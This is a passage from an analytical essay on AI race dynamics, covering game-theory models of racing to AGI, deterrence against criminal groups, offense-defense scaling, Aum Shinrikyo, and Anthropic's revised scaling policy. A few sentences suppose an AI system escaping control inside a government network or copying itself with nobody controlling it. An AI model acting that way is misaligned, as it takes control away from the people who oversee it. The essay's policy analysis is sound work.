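Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", where players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8, a disaster costs each player 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. A player would deploy an AGI worth more than 12.5 to beat its rival, but without a rival it would wait until the AGI was worth 262.5. A worse disaster widens this range. If the disaster costs 10,000, the upper value rises to 2,512.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

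Even a threshold of 262.5 is too low for the two players together, because it includes only one player's losses. An authority that cared about both would wait until the AGI was worth 512.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack avoids retaliation, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive a war would be. In his model of AGI, a player that holds back suffers just as much from its rival's mistake as from its own. He also infers that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself.

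The pressure is stronger if a government thinks its rival is less careful, because the expected loss from a disaster no longer cancels. Tan calls the difference the "saviour premium", which equals *D*, the loss from a disaster, multiplied by the difference between the two governments' chances of safety. If the government puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, and the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the premium is 50. That is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so the government would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from going first.

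This is probably the most persuasive reason for a lawful government to build a risky system, because it appeals to the same concern for safety that makes the government prefer restraint. But two rivals can each believe they are the careful one, and then both hurry. The premium also depends on the government's deployment preventing the rival's, which is hard to imagine when the rival is a gang with its own copy of an open-weight model.

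### What happens if waiting lowers the danger

The cancellation holds only if waiting leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. In the race with a prize of 100, if waiting cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1, then waiting is worth −100 and racing is still worth −150, so the government should wait. The two options are equal when waiting cuts the chance by five percentage points, because 0.05 × 1,000 equals the 50 that the government gives up by not racing.

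More generally, waiting is better if

cut in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > expected gain from racing

The size of the disaster now matters, because even a slight change in the chance of a very large disaster outweighs the prize. If the loss from a disaster would be 10,000, waiting is the better choice whenever it cuts the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. The same arithmetic favours racing if waiting would make a disaster more likely, as when a careless rival takes the lead. Tan's result that the size of the loss is irrelevant holds only when a government's decision has no effect on the chance of disaster.

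Waiting could reduce the danger in several ways. A rival that feels less threatened might test its system for longer. One fewer laboratory would be working under pressure, and thieves would have one fewer copy to steal. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so an official who thinks holding back lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points can't prove it to a colleague who thinks it raises the chance by two.

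In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with the length of research, although each extra year adds less than the one before. If two years of research give an 80% chance of a safe AGI, another two would raise it to 96%. But Tan compares leading with following only at the moment when one player deploys. He doesn't compare either with the case in which both wait two more years and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 4%. The players would need some way to wait together, and Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the rewards for going first unchanged.

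Another of his assumptions, that the follower gets almost nothing, fits AGI better than it fits hacking systems. A government that acquires a flaw-finding system some months after a rival can still use it to repair most of its software, and it may get much of the benefit by hiring someone else's system. If the follower's share of the prize is 0.25, the value at which a player rushes to deploy doubles. At a share of 0.4 it is five times as high, and at 0.5 the reason to rush disappears.

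Tan also assumes that a disaster harms both players equally, but an AI system that escapes control inside a government's own network will probably do the most harm there. Suppose that in the original example, a disaster lowers the government's payoff by an extra 300 if it has built a system. Racing is then worth −210 and waiting −200, so the government should wait. Tan's proposed remedies, financial liability for an unsafe developer and a share of the prize for the loser, change these same quantities.

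### When restraint can hold

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask why a country would speed up. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

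A country that accelerates alone increases its expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If it is less than *c*, they are in a *coordination game*, or stag hunt, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then adds 0.25 × 80 = 20 to a country's expected reward. The table uses these invented numbers to show the expected results for one shared cost below 20 and one above it.

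| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 30 for that country, −10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 10 each |

When the harm from a shared disaster is set at 10, a country facing a restrained rival gets a payoff of 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it accelerates. When the harm is set at 50, accelerating yields only 30, so the country holds back. The size of a shared disaster can therefore affect whether a country accelerates.

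But if the rival accelerates, the government should accelerate too, whichever cost applies. Accelerating gets it 50 rather than 30 when the cost is 10, and 10 rather than −10 when the cost is 50. The difference is 20 in both cases because the rival has already brought the cost on everyone, so the cost cancels out, as in Tan's model. Both models imply the same response to a rival that is certain to race. They differ on whether to treat the rival as certain to race. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while he describes countries already in one.

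So a government needs to know which situation it is in. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that treats a race as inevitable could start one that restraint might have prevented. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that pausing can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, but it treats whether they hold now as a separate question.

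Restraint could make sense even against a rival that is racing, if two racers are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues leave this possibility for later work. Suppose the shared cost in the example is 50 if one country accelerates and 80 if both do. A government whose rival accelerates then gets −20 by following and −10 by holding back. It should hold back whenever joining the race would add more than 20 to the shared cost.

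Countries also make these decisions repeatedly. In another version of the model, they choose a pace in each round and gain from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, if it ever does. If one country breaks an understanding, the other can respond in later rounds.

If the shared cost is 10, a country deciding only once would accelerate. Suppose instead that the countries choose again each round, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. Until then, each country earns 5 per round if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. A country can expect 105 in total if both hold back throughout, and 133 if it accelerates and its rival never reacts. But if the rival notices and accelerates from the next round on, the country that accelerated first can expect only about 91. Restraint is therefore the better choice, provided that each country can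 see what the other is doing and will respond.

The understanding becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, breaking the understanding is worth 65.5 and keeping it is worth 65, because the rival has less time to respond. Believing that a dangerous capability is months away can weaken restraint in the same way.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's behaviour. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different information. A country can go slowly more safely when it has evidence that its rival is keeping a promise to do the same, but it has a reason to hurry when it learns that the rival's engineers are nearly as good as its own. Inspectors could easily uncover both kinds of information at once. Tan warns that a country may rush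 out an unsafe system of its own if it learns that its rival is about to deploy.

Both countries in the RAND model also have the same view of the risks and rewards. If one country's leaders think disaster is unlikely and the other's think it is probable, the cautious country can't rely on fear of disaster to restrain its rival. Countries may also be able to sabotage each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND analysis of the United States and China, Root (2026) finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that each country does best by sabotaging the other when they choose only once.

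### How people behaved in a laboratory race

In these models, players work out what is in their interest and then do it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when facing a similar choice. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company racing to develop a technology.

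In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

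Unsafe moves increased a player's risk of a setback. Each pair played under a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were Unsafe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in six of ten rounds under the 90% maximum had a 54% risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

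Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would build up 68 each, but under the 90% maximum they would have a one in ten chance of keeping those points, so they would average about 7. Both players had a lot to gain from mutual restraint when the risk was high. Even so, participants often chose Unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe play. But participants played Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%, and willingness to take risks had no significant effect.

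The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. According to the paper's tables, participants in this version played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. People apparently responded to the difference between a small risk and a large one, but barely to the difference between two large ones.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose what to look for after the original predictions had failed, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, which estimate how several factors together relate to a decision, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move.

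That link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that analysis, the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant, and no longer significant when the researchers excluded the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

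This laboratory game gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they have no particular taste for risk. It can't show how often governments do the same. The participants were strangers playing a short game for small sums, while a government has advisers and rival departments, and its leaders answer for the results for years.

The game also leaves two central claims about AI races untested. Every participant had a competitor, so the results don't show how much less risk people would take without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas Tan's argument concerns disasters that harm everyone. Researchers could test this argument directly by making either player's Unsafe moves endanger both players' earnings and varying the size of the loss.

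Participants could also see their opponent's moves after every round, whereas governments usually have to infer a rival's behaviour from incomplete intelligence. If officials respond to a rival's risk-taking as these players seem to have done, a mistaken report that the rival has abandoned its precautions could make them abandon their own.

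## Does the argument still hold when the rival is a criminal group?

Much of the case for matching depends on how a rival reacts, so it is weaker against a criminal group than against a state. Criminal groups don't sign treaties or slow down when a government does, and there may be dozens of them, each making its own decisions.

A government might still hope that its system would deter attacks or protect people from them. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the harm from catastrophic terrorism with a formula that helps to separate these effects:

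expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. Defences such as patches reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, and preparations such as backups or antidotes reduce the harm if it does. Halving any one of these three factors halves the expected harm, so a government that can't deter a group can still greatly reduce the expected harm through defences and preparations.

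### Deterrence by punishment

*Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to retaliate. This is hard against criminal groups, which work through stolen accounts and rented computers and have little or no territory to threaten. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which would encourage attackers who expect to escape blame. Confusion over who carried out an attack could also lead to conflict between major powers.

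Hendrycks and his co-authors designed their deterrence plan for states. They expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give one of them lasting dominance. Such a project needs large data centres, which a rival can spot by satellite and attack. A gang running a downloaded model on rented machines has nothing comparable to lose. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't rely on threats against terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider "less predictable", and instead want to keep dangerous AI out of their hands.

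Punishment has some effect on groups that aren't states. A ransomware gang wants to keep its money and stay out of prison. Kempkey and colleagues note that some terrorist groups avoid indiscriminate killing because they depend on local people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. But neither restraint requires the government to have the same weapon as the group. A hacking system could help police break into a gang's network, but this would disrupt the gang whether or not it had known about the system beforehand, so it is a reason to have better investigative tools that is separate from deterrence.

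Deterrence is also harder when there are many groups. Even if a threat deters nine out of ten, the tenth can still attack, and that group may well be the most dangerous.

### Deterrence by denial

*Deterrence by denial* means convincing an attacker that an attack will fail or won't be worth the effort. This is well suited to deterring criminals who want money, since a hospital with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom. But they may choose another victim, so protecting one hospital can shift attacks to others unless defences improve everywhere. A group that wants destruction may keep trying however often it fails, in which case the defences don't deter it but still protect against its attacks.

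Good defences can also cope with a large number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between intruders trying to get through layers of defence and defenders trying to detect them. A small improvement in the defenders' relative speed can offset an exponentially larger number of attacks. Defenders can improve their relative speed partly by slowing everything else down. They can require human approval for risky actions, limit the rate of data transfers or lock suspicious accounts. Intruders often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

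Some defences last longer than others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model of financial systems that use AI agents. In the model, detection loses its value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep paying to renew it. Removing a dangerous function altogether protects against attackers of any ability. For example, a remote intruder can't shut down a hospital ventilator that has no network connection, however good the intruder's AI is. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows why the two defences differ but not by how much.

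### What one more dangerous project adds

If the government builds a system of its own, it adds to the number of parties that could cause a disaster. The warning from Rendall and colleagues about the least cautious party comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine *N* parties who can each take some step alone. Each wants to do good, estimates the value of the step with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful and each party has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

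P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the step has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single party has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. Many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and released them in 1859, and as a result rabbits became a pest across the whole country.

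Criminals don't fit the model behind the unilateralist's curse, because they aren't trying to do good. The curse applies better to developers deciding whether to publish a model, or to governments deciding whether to match a rival. If ten governments consider a pre-emptive project and nine reject it, the one that goes ahead will be the one with the highest estimate of the project's value, and that estimate is the most likely to be too high.

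Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position share information, hold a vote or require a higher estimate of the value of acting before they act alone. Under one set of assumptions, a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two parties could act, and above 1 when four could. A government inclined to match the group's AI should therefore treat its allies' refusal to do so as evidence that it may be wrong, unless they refused only because they expected it to act for them.

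Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, which counts against their own proposal. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the proposal. The objection applies more to whistleblowers than to governments, since a government building a secret weapon isn't defying an authority that suppresses dissent.

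The same formula can be used to calculate how much a government project adds to the danger from criminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten independent groups each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. If the government starts a project that also has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total rises to 19.9%. To bring it back to 18.3%, the project must cut each group's chance from 2% to about 1.8%.

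| Number of groups | Total chance without the project | Total chance with the project, if it protects nobody | Chance per group at which the project breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 64.3% | 1.96% |

The project would have to remove the danger completely if there were only one group, but with fifty groups it would need to reduce each one's chance of causing harm by only a fiftieth. So a large number of criminal groups can be an argument for matching, provided that the government's system protects against all of them. If the system only matches the gangs' capabilities, it adds danger with no benefit.

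Breaking even is also too low a standard if the government has safer options. If it could cut each group's chance of causing a disaster to 1.8% by countering the groups without building its own system, the total risk would fall to 16.6%. A project with its own 2% risk would have to cut each group's chance to 1.6% to match that. If the groups stole a copy of the government's system and this raised each one's chance to 2.2%, the total risk would be 21.5%.

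The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent. Ten gangs that use the same downloaded model against the same flaw may all succeed or all fail. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2%, the same as for a single group, and the project has to remove the danger completely to break even.

### When owning the same capability protects

With software flaws, a modest effort might provide the protection that the example requires. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an attacker and a defender who search the same software. It contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If they search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

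S = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 each it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first because each side finds flaws that the other misses, but the defender eventually runs out of flaws to fix.

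A defender still has reason to fix flaws in the early stages, because each additional fix reduces *S* for any given effort by the attacker. Each fix also works against every gang at once, whereas police have to find and punish gangs separately. If a gang's chance of causing a disaster is proportional to the number of unfixed flaws it knows about, fixing a tenth of the remaining flaws would cut that chance from 2% to 1.8%.

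A defender does even better if it finds the same flaws as the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised AI tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which by their analysis would favour defence. When gangs use an open-weight model, a government can download the same model and use it to check its country's software first. This gives it much of the protection without training a new system.

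The model generously assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it and that programmers add no new flaws. Defence wins in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that organisations must invest in defence, since an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. Power stations and water plants may go unpatched for years even when their operators are willing to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain that some of these systems can't stop running, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business.

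Missile defence works differently, because interceptors sometimes miss and nobody can build a solid wall of them around a ship. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, on average 2 out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Drones might be a better case for matching, because a defender's drones could hover around a target and destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender.

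Pathogens are much harder to defend against. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them to later research, but two conditions that produce the pattern in software seem to be missing. After discovering how a pathogen works, people still have to develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment, whereas fixing a software flaw is enough to make it harmless. There are also too many possible pathogens for a defender to prepare for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

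A government cannot protect people from a criminal group's pathogen just by keeping one of its own. Research on the government's pathogen might produce a vaccine, but the vaccine would help only if attackers used the same pathogen or a close relative. The research could also help attackers because, according to the report, AI work meant for defence can speed up offence too. A government would do better to invest in methods that work against many diseases, such as faster vaccine production, than to build an AI system for designing new ones.

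Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude from this contrast that dual-use technologies should spread widely if they favour defence, and be restricted if they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can attack critical infrastructure, because repairs reach the machines there so slowly. The same flaw-finding system may therefore favour defence when used on a web browser, which updates itself often, but attack when used on a water plant. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side has the overall advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence in either case. For a government considering a project, this means asking which machines or people the project would protect, and how soon.

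### Aum Shinrikyo

Japan faced a group with a weapon of mass destruction in the 1990s and chose not to match it. In June 1994, the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected a local man instead of the cult. On March 20, 1995, the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured.

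Police raided the cult's buildings two days later and arrested its leader in May. Parliament passed a law against making or possessing sarin, and in 1999 it passed another that let the authorities monitor the group. Hospitals and emergency services prepared for further chemical attacks. Having its own nerve agent would not have helped the government with any of this. It could not have used the weapon against the cult, whose members lived among other Japanese citizens, and owning it would not have helped treat the passengers.

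The cult's history shows the limits of deterrence. Its members carried out the attacks even though Japan punishes murder with death and their biological weapons had repeatedly failed. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how they sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near the Imperial Palace and other sites in 1990, but the toxin was so crudely made that it was harmless. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood, killing some pets and birds but hurting no people. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that these failures did not dissuade them. Technical difficulty protected the public for years, but the cult eventually succeeded with an easier weapon.

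Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained why chemical weapons were easier to make than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a trained person can "follow the recipe", while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". AI could make this hands-on skill less of a barrier if it can teach practical skills or operate laboratory equipment. So far there is limited evidence that it has. Kempkey and colleagues point out that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals didn't lead to a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out a plan remained difficult. They also found several attacks and plots in 2025 that people had used AI to plan, but little evidence that it improved the results.

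Japan's response may be a poor guide to AI for other reasons. An AI system that finds software flaws can help defenders learn what to fix, while sarin can't help doctors find an antidote, so a government that refuses to match may give up more than Japan did. Police could also raid the cult's buildings and seize its chemical stocks. A gang abroad can copy its AI system to another country in minutes, and police who arrest its members may not find every copy.

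Japan was also able to respond after the attack because the attack was limited. A government facing an engineered pandemic might not get that chance. That makes early prevention more important, but it doesn't make it more useful for the government to build a pathogen of its own. If the attacker is an AI system that nobody controls, there is no leader to arrest, and stopping it might require tools that can search for its copies across many networks. A government would then have a stronger reason to have some of the same abilities, as long as it could keep its own system under control.

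## How do companies and political leaders add to the pressure?

AI companies often defend building dangerous systems by saying that if they don't, someone worse will. Governments that want to match a rival make the same argument. Politicians now apply it to whole countries, and some leaders also want powerful AI for their own purposes.

### The argument that someone worse will build it

Sam Altman used the argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, some months before they helped found OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

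Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reasons similarly about its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concludes that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic each entered the field partly to keep it from someone worse, and other developers can now cite either company as a reason to hurry.

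The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Most people distrust this excuse, since a hired killer could use it too. Yet Glover thought that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it hard to refute. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), his view was that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people often wrongly believe their actions make none.

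Glover rejects the common reply "What if everyone did the same?" because this test can require a person to ignore how others will really behave. A country that depends on a balance of threats might conclude from the test that it should disarm, and an enemy might then destroy it. So a government can't dismiss the argument just by saying that the world would be safer if all governments held back.

Glover replies by looking for side effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research instead, which another applicant for the weapons job might not have done. Refusing on principle might also make such work a little less respectable, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's choice influences others, whose choices influence still more people. For example, when some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence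 in it and stop too.

He admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a lot to lose. But he adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Leading AI companies and large countries are closer to Russell's position, because competitors and governments watch what they do.

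### When is a builder replaceable?

A weapons scientist is fully replaceable only if someone equally able would do the same work at the same time. Similarly, an AI developer may be right that someone else will eventually build a system but wrong that they will build it just as soon.

Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. In an election, one vote either changes the winner or has no effect. In an electricity shortage, each extra heater makes the power cut slightly longer, even if nobody notices. Glover argues that people should count such small harms as fractions of the total. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager notices what any single bandit has taken, but all the lunches are gone. On Glover's account, each bandit is responsible for the loss of one lunch, because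 each took 100 beans in total.

One company is unlikely to determine whether a dangerous capability ever exists, but it can affect when the capability arrives. If twelve companies together bring a capability forward by a year, each is responsible for about a month on average. A month matters to a hospital that is still installing security fixes. A particular company's effect depends on how close its rivals are. If the leading company's nearest rival is three weeks behind, leaving the race delays the capability by about three weeks. If the rival is two years behind and learns mainly by imitating the leader, the delay could be longer than two years.

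A careful newcomer might still be worth having if it made the outcome safer, which depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company working alone has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company then enters, with an even chance of finishing first and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If the careless company changes nothing, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. If it cuts its precautions to keep up and its risk rises to 15%, the overall risk returns to 10%. If its risk rises to 18%, the overall risk is 11.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had never entered.

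This example also assumes that only the winner's system can cause harm, which isn't true of flaw-finding systems.

Companies, like rival governments, can each believe that they are the careful one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an executive who believes he has the best chance, perhaps 80%, of making superintelligence turn out well, and therefore thinks he must be first. A reader's comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the passage.

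A company that relies on this argument therefore has to show that staying out wouldn't delay the technology much and that taking part makes a real difference to safety. Anthropic has some evidence for the second claim. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union (Anthropic, 2026). That evidence concerns the policy Anthropic had until February 2026, when it changed the part that would have burdened the company most.

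### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

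Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends largely on its competitors. The main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The July 2026 version of the policy covers these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
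| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation people have in mind when they argue that someone worse will otherwise build the AI first. Even a company in the lead is bound only while it stays well ahead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make a model safe, it could go ahead before finishing the safety work once competitors had nearly caught up. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and the policy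 says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

When it announced the change, Anthropic said its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company also said that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that it might not be able to meet the strictest standards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

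Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it is a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought that meeting the old security standards by then could require a years-long pause. He doubted that a pause would prompt the rest of the world to act, because without convincing evidence of danger it might look like a false alarm. But he accepted that pausing alone as a warning might be the best option in some future situation.

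Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause. A company under such a rule might underreport the danger, so dropping the rule could lead to more honest reports.

Critics objected less to the new policy than to the way Anthropic had treated the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says almost nobody wanted the company to pause purely because it had promised to. He argues that a company should be held accountable for making a promise it was sure to break, even if breaking it was right. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky says the policy always allowed for revision but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for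 the impression that it had bound itself.

The original policy did contain an exception for competitors, and the range of actors it covered later widened. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them because of a competitor. Since February 2026 it has started with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

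Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer openness about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes fuller reports on risk. But they worry that the company has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy its weaker commitments without its reports. The change also makes it harder to defend building dangerous AI by arguing that a careful company will behave differently. For the most capable models, Anthropic's restraint now depends partly on companies it considers less careful.

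### How race talk moves between companies and governments

American companies tell their government that restraint would help China. In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* (August 2026), the economist Rogoff describes this as their main argument against regulation. In an essay the same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe this, but his company would also profit from lighter rules and weaker foreign competitors, so officials should treat such advice with caution.

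Government bodies use similar language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Such a programme would make the government a competitor in a race it might otherwise try to slow. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China.

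These statements don't show who persuaded whom. The commission made its proposal almost two years before Zuckerberg's essay, and politicians had their own reasons to worry about China. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China race. Companies are well placed for that role because officials often depend on them to explain what the newest systems can do and how far behind a rival is.

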